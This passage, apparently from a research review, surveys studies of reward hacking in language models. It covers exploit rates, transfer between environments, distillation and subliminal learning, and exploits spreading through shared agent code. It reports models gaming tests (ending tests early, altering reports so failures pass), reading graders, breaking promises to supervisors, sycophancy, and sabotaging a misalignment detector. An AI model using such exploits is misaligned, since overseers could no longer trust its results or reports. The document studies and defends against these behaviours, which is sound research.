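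A grader outside the model's reach recalculates the results. Separate rules search the record of the model's actions for exploits, so an attempt can be correct and still count as cheating. Thaman checked 50 flagged attempts by hand and found three false alarms. A check of 50 unflagged attempts found no missed exploits. The standard environment contains no deliberately planted weaknesses, but as in many public tests, the model can read files related to the grading.

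Thaman tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025, on both standard tasks and harder versions. The table shows eight of them.

| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
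| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The most informative comparison is between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, because they started from the same base model. V3's later training relied mainly on worked examples, while R1-Zero was trained directly from the base model by reinforcement learning. R1-Zero cheated far more in all four kinds of task. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are 0.1 to 2.6 per cent for V3 and 10.0 to 18.5 per cent for R1-Zero. But the two models differ in all of their later training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

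The harder tasks raise h by adding data and distractions and tightening limits, while keeping the same exploits available. All 13 models cheated more often on the harder tasks. The increase was too small to be statistically significant on its own for Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Opus 4.5, so the evidence is the consistent direction across models. The models that already cheated most had the largest increases in percentage points.

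Exploit rates also jumped in chains of five steps. The fifth step is the first that the grader checks against hidden data, so the model can't confirm that its work is right. This uncertainty makes honest work less likely to earn the reward, as a harder task does.

Among models with visible reasoning, 72 per cent of cheating attempts included an explicit justification, often about saving effort. One model compared e with h directly, writing that checking a folder of precomputed data would be "much more efficient than scanning hundreds of megabytes of raw logs". As in the log task described earlier, the exploit took less effort than honest work from its first use, so amortization isn't needed to explain the cheating.

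Thaman then made the environment harder to exploit with four changes. Each reduced cheating from a baseline of 6.5 per cent:

- protecting the grader and checking outputs strictly (3.8 per cent)
- removing access to unnecessary files (4.1 per cent)
- verifying each step of the work (4.4 per cent)
- varying intermediate outputs between attempts (5.2 per cent)

All four protections together brought the cheating rate down to 0.8 per cent. This was slightly better than the roughly 1.3 per cent that would have remained if each had removed its usual share of whatever the others left. The protections made cheating harder but barely affected honest work, with the rate of correct results at 83.2 per cent before and 82.8 per cent after.

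The remaining 0.8 per cent comes from a test of finished models, and cheating could become more common if developers used such an environment for further training. In the Prime Intellect experiment, "copper" and "ocean" started below that rate and reached half of all stories within about 45 updates. The comparison is rough, because the 0.8 per cent covers several exploits and models, and an exploit spreads only if it earns reward.

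### Narrow quirks and general habits

A model that cheats in one environment may have learned a trick that works only there, or a general habit of looking for ways to cheat. The network that found the Q\*bert bug had probably learned only a particular way to play Q\*bert. A language model that copies a disguised answer is harder to interpret. It may have learned to copy the number from one part of the prompt, or to search any prompt for leaked answers. Either way, it would earn the same reward in training and fail when researchers replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one.

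SimHack's data include nearly a thousand programming problems, and cheating on one could encourage cheating on others. But the problems shared the same weakness, so a narrow trick could spread among them as easily as a general habit of cheating. Thaman's results suggest that some models already tended to cheat before they were tested, since the benchmark didn't train them, but the results don't show where that tendency came from or what it consists of.

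The distinction affects the comparison between cheating and honest work, because a general habit of looking for exploits could reduce the effort of finding one in every new environment, even if no particular exploit works in more than one. To tell the habit from knowledge of one exploit, researchers have to train a model where one exploit works and then test it where that exploit fails but others are available.

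## Experiments on transfer to new environments

A model that has learned to interfere with the postage tests could carry three things into its next environment. Suppose the next task is to repair a payroll program.

- **A specific exploit.** The method that worked on the postage tests also works on the payroll tests, because developers built both environments in the same way.
- **Skill at finding exploits.** The old method fails, but practice has made the model better at searching, and it finds a new weakness in fifty steps instead of three hundred.
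- **Readiness to cheat.** The model searches no better than before, but it is more willing to use a weakness that it notices or that someone points out.

Knowing a specific exploit removes the discovery cost (F) in the new environment and leaves only the porting cost. Skill at finding exploits lowers F. Readiness to cheat doesn't reduce F, because a search takes as many steps as before. But a model that is more ready to cheat may start more searches and use more of the exploits it finds, so cheating can become more common even though no exploit has become easier to find.

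### Narrow and general exploits

Beren Millidge distinguished "high complexity" from "low complexity" hacks in *Preliminary Thoughts On Reward Hacking* (2025). A high complexity hack takes a long description and works in only one place, such as an exact series of joystick movements that triggers a bug in one Atari game. Low complexity hacks are short to describe and work in many places. Interfering with tests is an example, since nearly every coding environment has tests.

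The terms "simple" and "complex" come from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. Millidge compares a hack's complexity with that of the honest solution, so the same hack can be simple for a hard task and complex for an easy one. Even a superintelligent system would probably find it easier to write a standard sorting routine than to deceive the grader. But developers train models on tasks at the edge of the models' ability, where the honest solution is rarely that simple.

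Neural networks seem to learn simple solutions more readily than complex ones. If so, larger models and more varied tasks should make high complexity hacks rarer, because a memorised series of movements is hard to describe and useless in other tasks. The same bias would also favour low complexity hacks over honest work. Millidge writes that he had worried little about reward hacking because his examples came from Atari, and that o3's cheating on code looked like the low complexity kind. By 2026 he thought this was true of cheating by frontier models in general.

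He offered the argument as early thinking, without experiments. The argument also leaves open what a model has learned when its cheating generalises. The model could have learned one exploit that works in a thousand environments, or a policy of looking for weaknesses everywhere, and both are low-complexity hacks. Patching the shared weakness would stop the exploit in all thousand environments, but a model with the policy would still look for other weaknesses.

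### Finding exploits in unfamiliar environments

In 2026, researchers tested this with reinforcement learning alone. They trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b, on a large and varied set of coding environments that had weaknesses, and never told the models about them. Earlier experiments had usually offered one to three exploits that worked every time. Here the models needed more than a handful of exploits, some of which depended on the details of the problem.

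There was less variety than there appeared to be. One environment had many tests that a model could not overwrite or pass with special cases, so the researchers expected it to reason afresh on each task. Instead, gpt-oss-120b found a way to make the testing process report success whatever the code did. The same exploit then worked on every task in that environment with almost no adaptation.

Both models learned to cheat, and both cheated more often in environments they had not trained on. In one of these, the researchers expected a model to speed up a calculation by using more processors than it was allowed. The model cheated more as training went on, but mostly by doing the slow work outside the timed period, which the researchers had not foreseen.

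In other environments the models did surprisingly badly. They often tried the first exploit they came up with and then stopped, or misjudged what would earn the reward. In one environment, a maze, a file contained the reward function. The models usually didn't look for it, but the few times a model found it, it exploited the weakness successfully. The researchers concluded that training had taught the models a set of particular strategies and some inclination to use them, but little of the persistence needed to exploit a new environment.

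This RL-only study is therefore good evidence that specific exploits transfer, and fairly good evidence against a large gain in skill. The training included a slight length penalty, which may have discouraged long searches. The researchers also warn that their training may have been too short or too weak, and nearly all of it was in software.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained the smaller gpt-oss-20b on a subset of the same environments. They then gave it programming problems whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass them only by cheating. The cheating rate rose from 3 to 38 per cent on one set of these problems but only slightly on another, drawn from larger software projects, so transfer was uneven even within coding.

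*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest sign that training can improve the search for exploits itself. Liu, Mou and colleagues built 72 simulated rule systems in areas such as finance, health care and immigration. A model reads the rules and the scoring criteria and writes a strategy, and a second language model works out what the strategy would achieve. Whenever a strategy exploits a loophole, the system patches the rules, and later strategies that violate the patch earn nothing.

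In 32 of the systems, Liu and colleagues used real regulations with the historical patches removed. With reinforcement learning, the model found 61 per cent of the loopholes those patches had closed. Without training, it found 54 per cent when it simply made the same number of attempts, and 43 per cent when it saw a growing list of patches. On 20 invented rule systems, 34.2 per cent of the trained model's distinct strategies matched none of the known loopholes, compared with 28.5 per cent for the untrained model with the list of patches. These figures count strategies the model found while training on the same rules, so they show better searching within a rule system but don't test whether the skill transfers to an unfamiliar one.

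The patches may explain why training improved the search here but seemed to do little for it in the coding environments. A model that interferes with the same weak tests in every episode has no reason to search again. In the simulated regulations, an exploit brings no further reward once it has succeeded, so training rewards whatever helps the model find another. This training setup is unusual, though, and its loopholes are in written rules rather than in the program that grades a coding task.

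Neither experiment measured F directly. To do that, researchers would have to count the steps a model needs to find its first exploit in a new environment, both before and after it has learned to cheat elsewhere.

### Willingness to use a known weakness

In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues removed the search for exploits almost entirely. They trained models to imitate conversations in which an assistant games a scoring rule stated in the prompt. In a typical task, the user requests a thank-you note and explains that the score depends on how many phrases like "grateful" the note contains. Many of the tasks have nothing to do with computers.

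The trained models cheated more on tasks they had not seen, including more realistic tasks and ones where the cheating was more flagrant. Some also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to any score. On tasks where the model already has the scoring rule, exploiting the grader takes no skill, so the increase in cheating on those tasks reflects a greater readiness to cheat.

*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* gives similar evidence from a larger dataset of 8,993 tasks, which differ in how much harm the cheating would do and in whether anyone is watching. Again the prompts explain the scoring and contain what a model needs to work out whether cheating can succeed. After training on hacks that do little harm, models successfully cheated much more often on tasks where the harm was more serious. Human reviewers judged that 88 per cent of the tasks with a weakness worked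 as intended, but only 64 per cent of those without one. The results rest mainly on the tasks with a weakness.

Readiness may even cross between subjects that share no exploits. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained a "Hacker" model to earn high scores from a fixed reward model, a network that estimates how much people would like an answer. A second network, the "Auditor", tried to tell the Hacker's exploits from good answers, and the Hacker also earned reward for deceiving it. Beigi and colleagues measured three kinds of exploit:

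- *sycophancy*, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user disagrees
- padding, in which it writes long answers to please the reward model
- code gaming, in which it satisfies the visible tests without solving the problem

Training on code gaming alone raised the sycophancy rate from 36.2 to 58.7 per cent. Training on sycophancy alone raised code gaming from 4.2 to 28.3 per cent. Interfering with a test doesn't flatter a user, so learning a specific exploit can't explain either change. Greater skill at finding exploits is also unlikely to explain the rise in sycophancy, since agreeing with a user takes no searching.

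The Auditor's scores are another reason to doubt that the Hacker transferred an exploit between environments. An Auditor trained on sycophancy or padding scored 0.75 to 0.77 at detecting the other (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The score was only 0.55 to 0.62 between code gaming and either of them. Code gaming looked quite different from sycophancy inside the reward model, even though practice at one increased the other.

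It is less clear how much of the increase comes from learning to cheat, because Beigi and colleagues compared the Hacker with the model it started from, not with one trained for the same time on honest coding. Further training can change a model's answers in many ways, and giving in to a user is only a rough sign of readiness to cheat.

### Looking for the grader

Reward-seeking is a more general form of readiness, and it is hard to tell apart from honest work by watching what a model does. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what a model believes about its grader.

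Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, made two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbook pages. One copy learned that the grader rewards code with double quotation marks while users prefer single ones, and the other learned the reverse. They then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks that mentioned neither preference.

Let f be a feature such as double quotation marks. Let R(G_f, D_¬f) be how often f appears when the model believes that the grader G wants it and another party D wants the opposite. The measure of reward-seeking is

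gap = R(G_f, D_¬f) − R(G_¬f, D_f).

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the opposing party's. The opposing party is necessary because, in early tests with one party at a time, models tended to assume that everyone else shared that party's preference, so a model might adopt the grader's style to please the user.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training) from one OpenAI run, which trained o3 for capability and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. When the conflict did not involve the grader, the gaps changed comparatively little.

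The same trend appeared in tests of honesty. In one, a model must promise its supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but can't finish its task without the tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise after learning what the grader rewards.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

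A test that gave the model an incentive to falsify reports had a similar result. The documents describe what the grader rewards, so these experiments measure the model's readiness to exploit a weakness it already knows about, but not the effort of finding one.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tasks. After that training, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, up from 33, and 15 points for Kimi K2.5, up from 2. The documents discussed only coding style, not the exploits these models had learned, so a narrow habit of altering tests would not explain the change.

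Some checkpoints also searched for or read the grading program in up to a third of attempts in tests designed to reveal reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, describes an example in which a user asks a late checkpoint for a random odd number. A stray block of data nearby indicates that a grader rewards even numbers, and the model answers 4.

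Looking for the grader is more reusable than any particular exploit, because every environment has a grader that computes the reward, while an exploit works only where a particular weakness exists. Knowing what the grader checks can help in almost any environment, and where the checks are sound, it leads the model to do the task. The strategy remains useful after a patch, since the model can examine the patched grader in the same way.

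The earlier accounting shows how large the advantage could be. Suppose an exploit takes 300 steps to discover and works in 10 environments, or 30 steps per environment. A habit of looking for the grader might take 3,000 steps to learn but work in 1,000 environments, with 5 more steps in each to find the grader or guess what it checks. That comes to 3 + 5 = 8 steps per environment, even though the habit takes ten times as many steps to learn.

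The evidence that training produces this habit is still narrow. All four checkpoints come from a single run, and most of the tasks were short. The rise was clear on two of the four main sets of coding tasks and mixed on the other two. Højmark and colleagues stress that reward-seeking can depend on context, so a model might think about graders when it writes code and ignore them in conversation. Another researcher found no such rise in Olmo 3.

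### A partial replication

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat in its production environments became misaligned much more widely. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, using two sizes each of the open models Olmo 3 and gpt-oss. They gave the models difficult programming problems with three planted exploits. Some models read a description of the exploits in the prompt, along with a request not to use them, while others had trained beforehand on about 70,000 invented documents that described the exploits.

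After training on the documents, the models mentioned the planted exploits 25 to 30 per cent of the time when asked general questions about reward hacking, compared with 0 to 7 per cent for the original models. But before reinforcement learning, they hardly ever cheated unless a prompt encouraged it. During reinforcement learning, the documents alone were enough for both Olmo models to learn to cheat, but not for either gpt-oss model. With the description in the prompt, all four models learned to cheat under most settings, even though they were asked not to.

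Cheating did not consistently spread to other kinds of misconduct. The prompted runs that Golechha and colleagues singled out as the worst had overall misalignment scores between 4.0 and 6.4 per cent. The highest overall score among models seeded by documents alone was 12.8 per cent, mostly because that model framed a colleague in 65 per cent of attempts. It scored between 2.5 and 5.5 per cent on three other tests. It is uncertain whether cheating caused even this increase, because a comparison model that could not cheat in training also drifted towards misconduct.

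Golechha and colleagues found that some of the seeded documents made Olmo 32B and gpt-oss-120b more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, which Anthropic had not seen in its own models. Part of what looks like transfer from cheating could therefore come from the documents themselves.

These results are evidence against the idea that cheating in training makes a model misbehave more generally. But framing a colleague is very different from exploiting a weak test, and the results don't measure whether the model would cheat in a new coding environment or how quickly it would find an exploit there. In the RL-only study, models scored close to zero on tests of wider misconduct but cheated more on unfamiliar coding tasks.

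### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the new test demands.

| Experiment | How the models learned to cheat | What the new test supplied | Transfer it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| *School of Reward Hacks* | Imitation, on many subjects | The scoring rule | Readiness |
| Beigi and colleagues | Reinforcement learning in one domain | A chance to exploit a different domain | Mainly readiness |
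| Højmark and colleagues | A long run of reinforcement learning on o3 | A belief about the grader | Readiness |
| Liu and colleagues | Reinforcement learning with a patch after each exploit | The rules and scoring criteria, in the same systems | Skill, but only within one rule system |
| RL-only study | Reinforcement learning on coding environments | Often nothing beyond the task | All three |
| Golechha and colleagues | Reinforcement learning with three seeded exploits | A chance for unrelated misconduct | The broadest form of readiness |

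A model can try to satisfy whatever grader it faces and still be poor at finding out how that grader works. This would explain why Højmark and colleagues measured large gaps even though models in the maze seldom looked for the reward file. It would also mean that much of the strongest evidence for broad transfer has little bearing on F.

Training by imitation and training by reinforcement may also generalise differently. The researchers who used only RL found that both of their starting models could become broadly misaligned when trained to imitate examples of bad behaviour instead. The models could generalise widely, so something about the reinforcement learning or the environments kept the change narrow.

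One possible factor is the number of exploits. Golechha and colleagues suggest that a model facing three simple exploits will memorise them, and that greater variety might force it to learn a general method. This agrees with the theory that diversity favours reward-seeking. But the model in the RL-only study faced a greater variety and learned a toolkit of specific exploits rather than a general method, so the researchers considered the opposite possibility, that a few repeated exploits give a model a stronger identity as a cheat. Neither group varied only the number of exploits.

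Earlier training also matters. Khursheed and colleagues first taught some models a set of principles that included never gaming an evaluation. These models still learned to cheat on coding tasks when reinforcement learning rewarded it, but they continued to cheat less than the original gpt-oss-20b on the written tasks from *School of Reward Hacks*. A model can become more likely to cheat in environments where cheating was rewarded and remain unlikely to cheat elsewhere, so testing it in only one of those settings would be misleading about the other.

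## Experiments on passing exploits to other agents and later models

Specific exploits, skill at finding exploits and readiness to cheat can pass between models as well as between environments, so one model's search can spare another the discovery cost (F). Researchers have tested several ways of passing them on, including worked solutions, documents, prompts and code that agents share.

### Cheating in a teacher's worked solutions

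Developers often train a small model to imitate the output of a stronger one, which is called *distillation*. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a small task to test whether distillation can pass on an exploit. The model receives some numbers and a target, and has to reach the target with arithmetic, using each number exactly once. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 26, for example, 3 × 7 + 5 works. The model returns two files, one containing the puzzle and the other containing the test that checks the answer, so it can cheat by disabling the test or by changing the puzzle into one it can solve.

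The training reward depends mainly on whether the returned test passes. A separate check against the original puzzle shows whether the model really solved it, but this check isn't used in training. An attempt that passes the test but fails the check counts as cheating.

To get worked solutions, the researchers collected about 16,000 attempts from a teacher model, OpenAI's o4-mini. Nobody asked it to cheat, but it occasionally did when it couldn't find an answer. The researchers kept every attempt that passed the returned test, a common way to filter such data. That left 15,599 examples, of which about 1.2 per cent (just under 190) were cheats.

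Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight open models, with three to eight billion parameters, by reinforcement learning alone. Two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat, while the other six got better at the puzzles. The researchers then fine-tuned the resistant models on the teacher's examples and repeated the reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned models still almost never cheated when reinforcement learning began, so a test at that point would have found little wrong.

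Some of the models started to cheat within about 100 updates. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached cheating rates of 80 to 90 per cent during training, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96.3 per cent of puzzles in the final evaluation. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20 per cent. Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated at all, although it had seen the same examples. The researchers speculate that its earlier training differed in some relevant way.

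In the two models that cheated most, the rate of real solutions fell as cheating spread. A real solution earned as much reward as a successful cheat, but honest attempts sometimes fail and disabling the test almost never does, so cheating earns more on average. In the replicator equation, that difference is enough for the exploit to displace a skill the model already has.

### How much contamination is enough

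Khalifa and colleagues tested whether the resistant small models had seen too few cheats by building sets of 2,000 examples in which 5, 10 or 20 per cent were cheats. Three small models started cheating earlier when the proportion of cheats was higher. Llama-3.2-3B's cheating rate ended near 80 per cent at all three proportions. With 5 per cent cheats, the rate levelled off at about 19 per cent for Qwen2.5-3B and about 40 per cent for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. Both reached 45 to 52 per cent with 10 or 20 per cent cheats.

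The researchers conclude that the proportion of cheats matters, whereas earlier work on poisoned training data found that a fixed number of bad examples was enough for a data set of any size. But the total in this test is always 2,000, so a higher proportion also means more cheats, and the test can't separate the two effects. The first experiment helps separate them because it used more cheats in a lower proportion. Llama-3.2-3B cheated on fewer than 20 per cent of puzzles after seeing nearly 190 cheats among 15,599 examples in that experiment, but on about 80 per cent after seeing 100 cheats among 2,000. The additional honest examples may have protected the model by making it better at the puzzles, which would lower the exploit's advantage.

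The results for Qwen2.5-3B are consistent with this. It cheated on about 60 per cent of puzzles after reinforcement learning alone, but on only about 19 per cent after fine-tuning on data in which 5 per cent of the examples were cheats. A mostly honest teacher may have made this model more honest.

### What the student inherits

The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always cheated by disabling the test, as o4-mini had done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had found its own way to cheat through reinforcement learning, always changed the puzzle's target instead. The two models differ in size as well as training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training, but it suggests that the fine-tuned model learned a particular method from the worked examples as well as a tendency to use it.

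The inherited exploit also displaced other strategies. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96.3 per cent of puzzles when it always chose its most probable next word, and on 85.0 per cent when it chose words at random according to their probabilities. The model that found its own exploit cheated about 60 per cent of the time either way.

The researchers then tested the trained models on two sets of ordinary programming problems, HumanEval and the harder LeetCodeDataset. Each model could see at most three of each problem's tests. A second language model judged whether a solution cheated, for instance by storing the answers to the visible tests. The table gives the share of cheats among solutions that passed the visible tests.

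| Model | HumanEval, before training | HumanEval, after reinforcement learning | LeetCodeDataset, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% | 38% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | not stated | 17% | 10% |

Qwen3-8B's rate was only 3 per cent after fine-tuning, so most of its increase came with reinforcement learning. Storing visible answers is a different exploit from disabling a test, which suggests that the model picked up a readiness to cheat rather than the teacher's method. The size of the effect is harder to judge, because the rates leave out solutions that failed the visible tests. If training on arithmetic puzzles made a model worse at programming, fewer of its honest solutions would pass, and cheats would make up a larger share of the solutions counted even if it cheated no more often than before.

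### Removing the cheats, and other remedies

The simplest remedy worked best. Khalifa and colleagues removed every cheat from the teacher's examples and repeated the training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, even though the model could still have exploited the weak test. The model solved about 78 per cent of the puzzles, the best result under any condition.

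This kind of filter needs a reliable check of whether each answer is right, though only once, before training. The other remedies apply during reinforcement learning, after the student has already seen the cheats:

- **Penalties.** The researchers took 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 off the reward for a cheat. It still earned more than a failed attempt but less than a real solution. Larger penalties worked better, and the model continued to improve at the puzzles.
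- **Instructions not to cheat.** These stopped cheating fastest, but the model also stopped solving many of the puzzles. Under the stricter wording, its rate of real solutions fell to zero.
- **Inoculation prompting.** Developers tell the model to use the exploit during training and remove that instruction afterwards. The model cheated in nearly every training attempt and hardly ever once the instruction was gone, though its honest performance only partly recovered.

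Each of these kept cheating below 20 per cent, if the inoculated model is measured without the instruction. The penalty also reduced cheating on problems outside the training task. As the penalty increased, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's cheating rate fell from 38 to 15 per cent on HumanEval and from 14 to 3 per cent on LeetCodeDataset. Applying the penalty doesn't require knowing the right answer, because in this task a model can cheat only by changing a part of the files it should leave alone, and a simple comparison of the files detects that.

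### Readiness to cheat in unrelated data

A filter can remove only the cheats it detects, so it may miss a trait passed on through *subliminal learning*. This is when a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's output even though the output is unrelated to the trait. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a readiness to cheat can pass between models in this way.

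The teacher was the open model Qwen3.6-27B. The researchers added a fixed pattern to its internal activity that made it try to cheat in a chess environment, where the opponent is so strong that the model can win only by tampering with the game. They then had the teacher continue lists of numbers, kept 100,000 answers that contained only numbers and separators, and trained fresh copies of the same model on them.

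The cheating teacher's students won 43.2 per cent of their chess games and tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model. Students that learned from the numbers of an ordinary teacher, or of a teacher with a random pattern added, cheated in at most 7.3 per cent of games, so training on numbers doesn't by itself make a model cheat. Each student played only 64 games, but all three of the cheating teacher's students cheated in at least half of them.

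The students received no description of an exploit from their teacher, and the original model could already cheat at chess occasionally, so what they inherited was mainly a readiness to cheat. Dubiński and colleagues found that learned skills can pass the same way. A student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent after it trained on unrelated answers from a teacher that had practised the task. In principle, skill at finding exploits could also spread this way, which would lower F for the student from the start.

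One important limit is that the chess students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next piece of text, which contain much more information than the numbers themselves. In a related experiment on a habit of answering in French after a woman's name, students that saw only the text needed about fifty times as much data for a weaker effect. Another limit is that the teacher and student have to start from the same model. A model from a different family didn't improve at all when the researchers trained it on the letter-counting teacher's answers. They present the results as proof that such transfer is possible, and don't claim that it matters in commercial training.

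### Documents and prompts that describe exploits

A model can also learn of an exploit by reading about it. In Anthropic's 2025 study of its production coding environments, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues described the exploits either in the prompt for each coding task or in invented documents that the models read before reinforcement learning. The replication by Golechha and colleagues used the same two methods. Anthropic mixed the documents with varying amounts of ordinary text.

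One exploit ends the testing early in a way that looks like success, another returns a value that counts as equal to any expected answer, and a third changes the report so that failures appear as passes. All three work on almost any task that uses the same testing software, so a model that learns one needs almost no work to adapt it to a new task.

The model then misbehaved more widely, including by cooperating with malicious users. The Decoder reports that when the researchers asked it to help write code for the study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. Standard training on human feedback made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when programming.

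The model didn't have to spend any effort discovering the exploits, so the study doesn't estimate how likely Anthropic's environments were to teach them to a model without help. The set-up is still realistic in one respect, because people publish descriptions of exploits.

In the replication, reading the documents only slightly raised the rate of unprompted cheating before reinforcement learning, from a starting rate of zero. The Olmo models later learned to cheat with the documents alone, but the gpt-oss models did not. When Golechha and colleagues accidentally combined the documents with prompts that described the exploits, all the models learned to cheat.

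Warning a model about an exploit can also teach it the exploit. Hu and colleagues, from Meta and Duke University, trained four open models on about 47,000 invented documents built around seven facts. Six of the facts describe a form of cheating as misaligned, and three of those six describe the exploits from the Anthropic study. After reinforcement learning on hard programming problems, with no mention of cheating in the prompt, all four models used the exploits. In a separate version without the documents, the prompts described the exploits and forbade them. This delayed cheating and made it somewhat rarer, but didn't prevent it.

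The problems were so hard that these models could seldom solve them, so the exploits had almost no honest rewards to compete with.

### Exploits in code that agents share

Hu and colleagues then used two of the trained models as *sources*, to see whether agents that had not gone through this training would copy them. One source, based on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, usually altered the test report, and the other, based on Gemma-3-12B, usually ended the testing early. The *targets* were 14 ordinary models, several much more capable than the sources.

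Each target received a new problem and three, five or ten of a source's solutions to other problems. It was told that these solutions had passed the automated tests, but it wasn't told to cheat. The researchers counted a submission as a cheat only if it contained one of the three exploits, passed the weak tests and failed a stricter check that the exploits couldn't affect. They reviewed by hand 400 submissions labelled as cheats and agreed with every label.

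| Target | Altered report, 3 examples | Altered report, 10 examples | Early ending, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.8% | 76.7% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
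| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

A low rate can reflect unwillingness or a lack of understanding. GPT-5.5 could surely have copied the exploit, so its low rate is probably due to unwillingness, but a weaker model may not have understood what it was looking at. High rates are also ambiguous, because an agent that copies an exploit without understanding it still passes. The exploit that alters the report comes in a separate file that looks like ordinary testing code, and a target might include it because the team seems to use it. That would explain why it spread much more readily than the exploit that ends the run early, which looks out of place in a solution.

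To see what made exploits spread from a source, the researchers also tested source models that had read the documents but had no reinforcement learning, and models that had the same reinforcement learning but had not read the documents. Almost nothing spread from either kind, and the highest rate for any target was 2.1 per cent. Both kinds rarely passed even the weak tests, so the researchers gave them extra attempts to collect enough passing solutions. The result is therefore better evidence about how a source acquires an exploit than about how exploits spread. Reinforcement learning alone apparently didn't find the exploits, which supports the view that discovery can be a barrier. The documents removed that barrier, and reinforcement learning then made the exploits common.

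How the source got the exploit may not matter much once it is in the shared code. The researchers instructed an untrained Gemma-3-12B to cheat and to encourage others to do the same. It produced early endings about as often as the trained source did, and these early endings spread to targets at similar rates.

In another experiment, a target whose first attempt failed could see the error messages and try again for up to eight rounds. Given ten examples of the altered report, GPT-5.5 cheated in 24.9 per cent of these episodes and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 19.2 per cent. The examples gave each target a known exploit that took little effort to use, and some targets ignored it at first and used it only after honest work had failed.

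The exploits also spread through shared memory and written plans. When models worked alongside the report-altering source for 12 rounds with a shared memory, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 28.7 per cent of its submissions, while GPT-5.5 never did. The sources could also pass on an exploit without writing code, by acting as planners and describing an approach in words for another agent to carry out. Llama-3.3-70B, which had copied almost nothing from the shared code, cheated on 40.9 per cent of problems when the report-altering source planned the work and revised its plans after each failure. No model cheated on more than 1 per cent of problems when the planner was honest.

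Cheating can also increase an agent's influence over a team. When another model assigned each problem to one of four agents based on their records, it often assigned more problems to a cheating source than to an honest version of the same model. The extra assignments put more cheats where other agents can see them.

### Growth and decay along a chain

Hu and colleagues used chains of six targets to test whether an exploit disappears once the agent that introduced it is gone. The first target received solutions from a source, and each later target received them from the one before it. Any solution that passed the weak tests could be handed on, honest or not.

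Across all the problems, the share of cheats gradually fell as honest solutions accumulated. The researchers then limited each chain to problems that the target model could solve honestly in at most half of its attempts. On those problems, cheating persisted in several chains long after the source had left, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro the early ending became more common from one agent to the next.

The exploit also changed as it passed down the chain. Gemini 3.1 Pro's agents embedded the early ending in otherwise normal code and added comments to justify it. The comments became more frequent and more persuasive further down the chain. Later agents made the exploit easier to adopt, although no one had trained them to do so. After ten examples from the sixth agent, 87.1 per cent of Qwen3-235B's submissions cheated, compared with 15.6 per cent after ten examples from the original source.

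A theorem in the study gives the condition for growth. Let x be the share of cheats among the passing solutions that one agent hands on, and suppose the next agent sees k of these, chosen at random. If x is small, the chance that exactly one of the k is a cheat is about kx, and the chance of two or more is negligible. Let θ₁ be the probability that the agent produces a successful cheat after seeing exactly one, and u₀ the probability that it passes the tests after seeing none. The theorem assumes that an agent that has seen no cheats never cheats. About kxθ₁ of its attempts are then cheats, and about u₀ of its attempts pass, so the next agent's share is approximately

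x′ ≈ Rx, where R = kθ₁/u₀.

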